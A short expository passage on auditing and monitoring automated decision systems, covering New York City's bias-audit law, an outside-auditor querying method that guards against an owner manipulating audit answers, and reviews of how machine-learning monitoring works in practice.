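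The 2026 guidance for American banks only recommends monitoring, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated decision systems. Ajarra and Basu, who cite the law, study how an outside auditor can query a model to compare groups' rates of positive decisions without waiting for outcomes. They also consider a model owner who changes the answers during an audit to hide a gap between groups. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the answers with the decisions real applicants received.

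There is still little published evidence on whether monitoring works in practice. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study, found only a few recent reports on monitoring systems in live clinical use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the wider field, describes the same trade-off as the loan example. Methods that measure errors need true labels, while methods that compare distributions may detect changes that don't affect performance.
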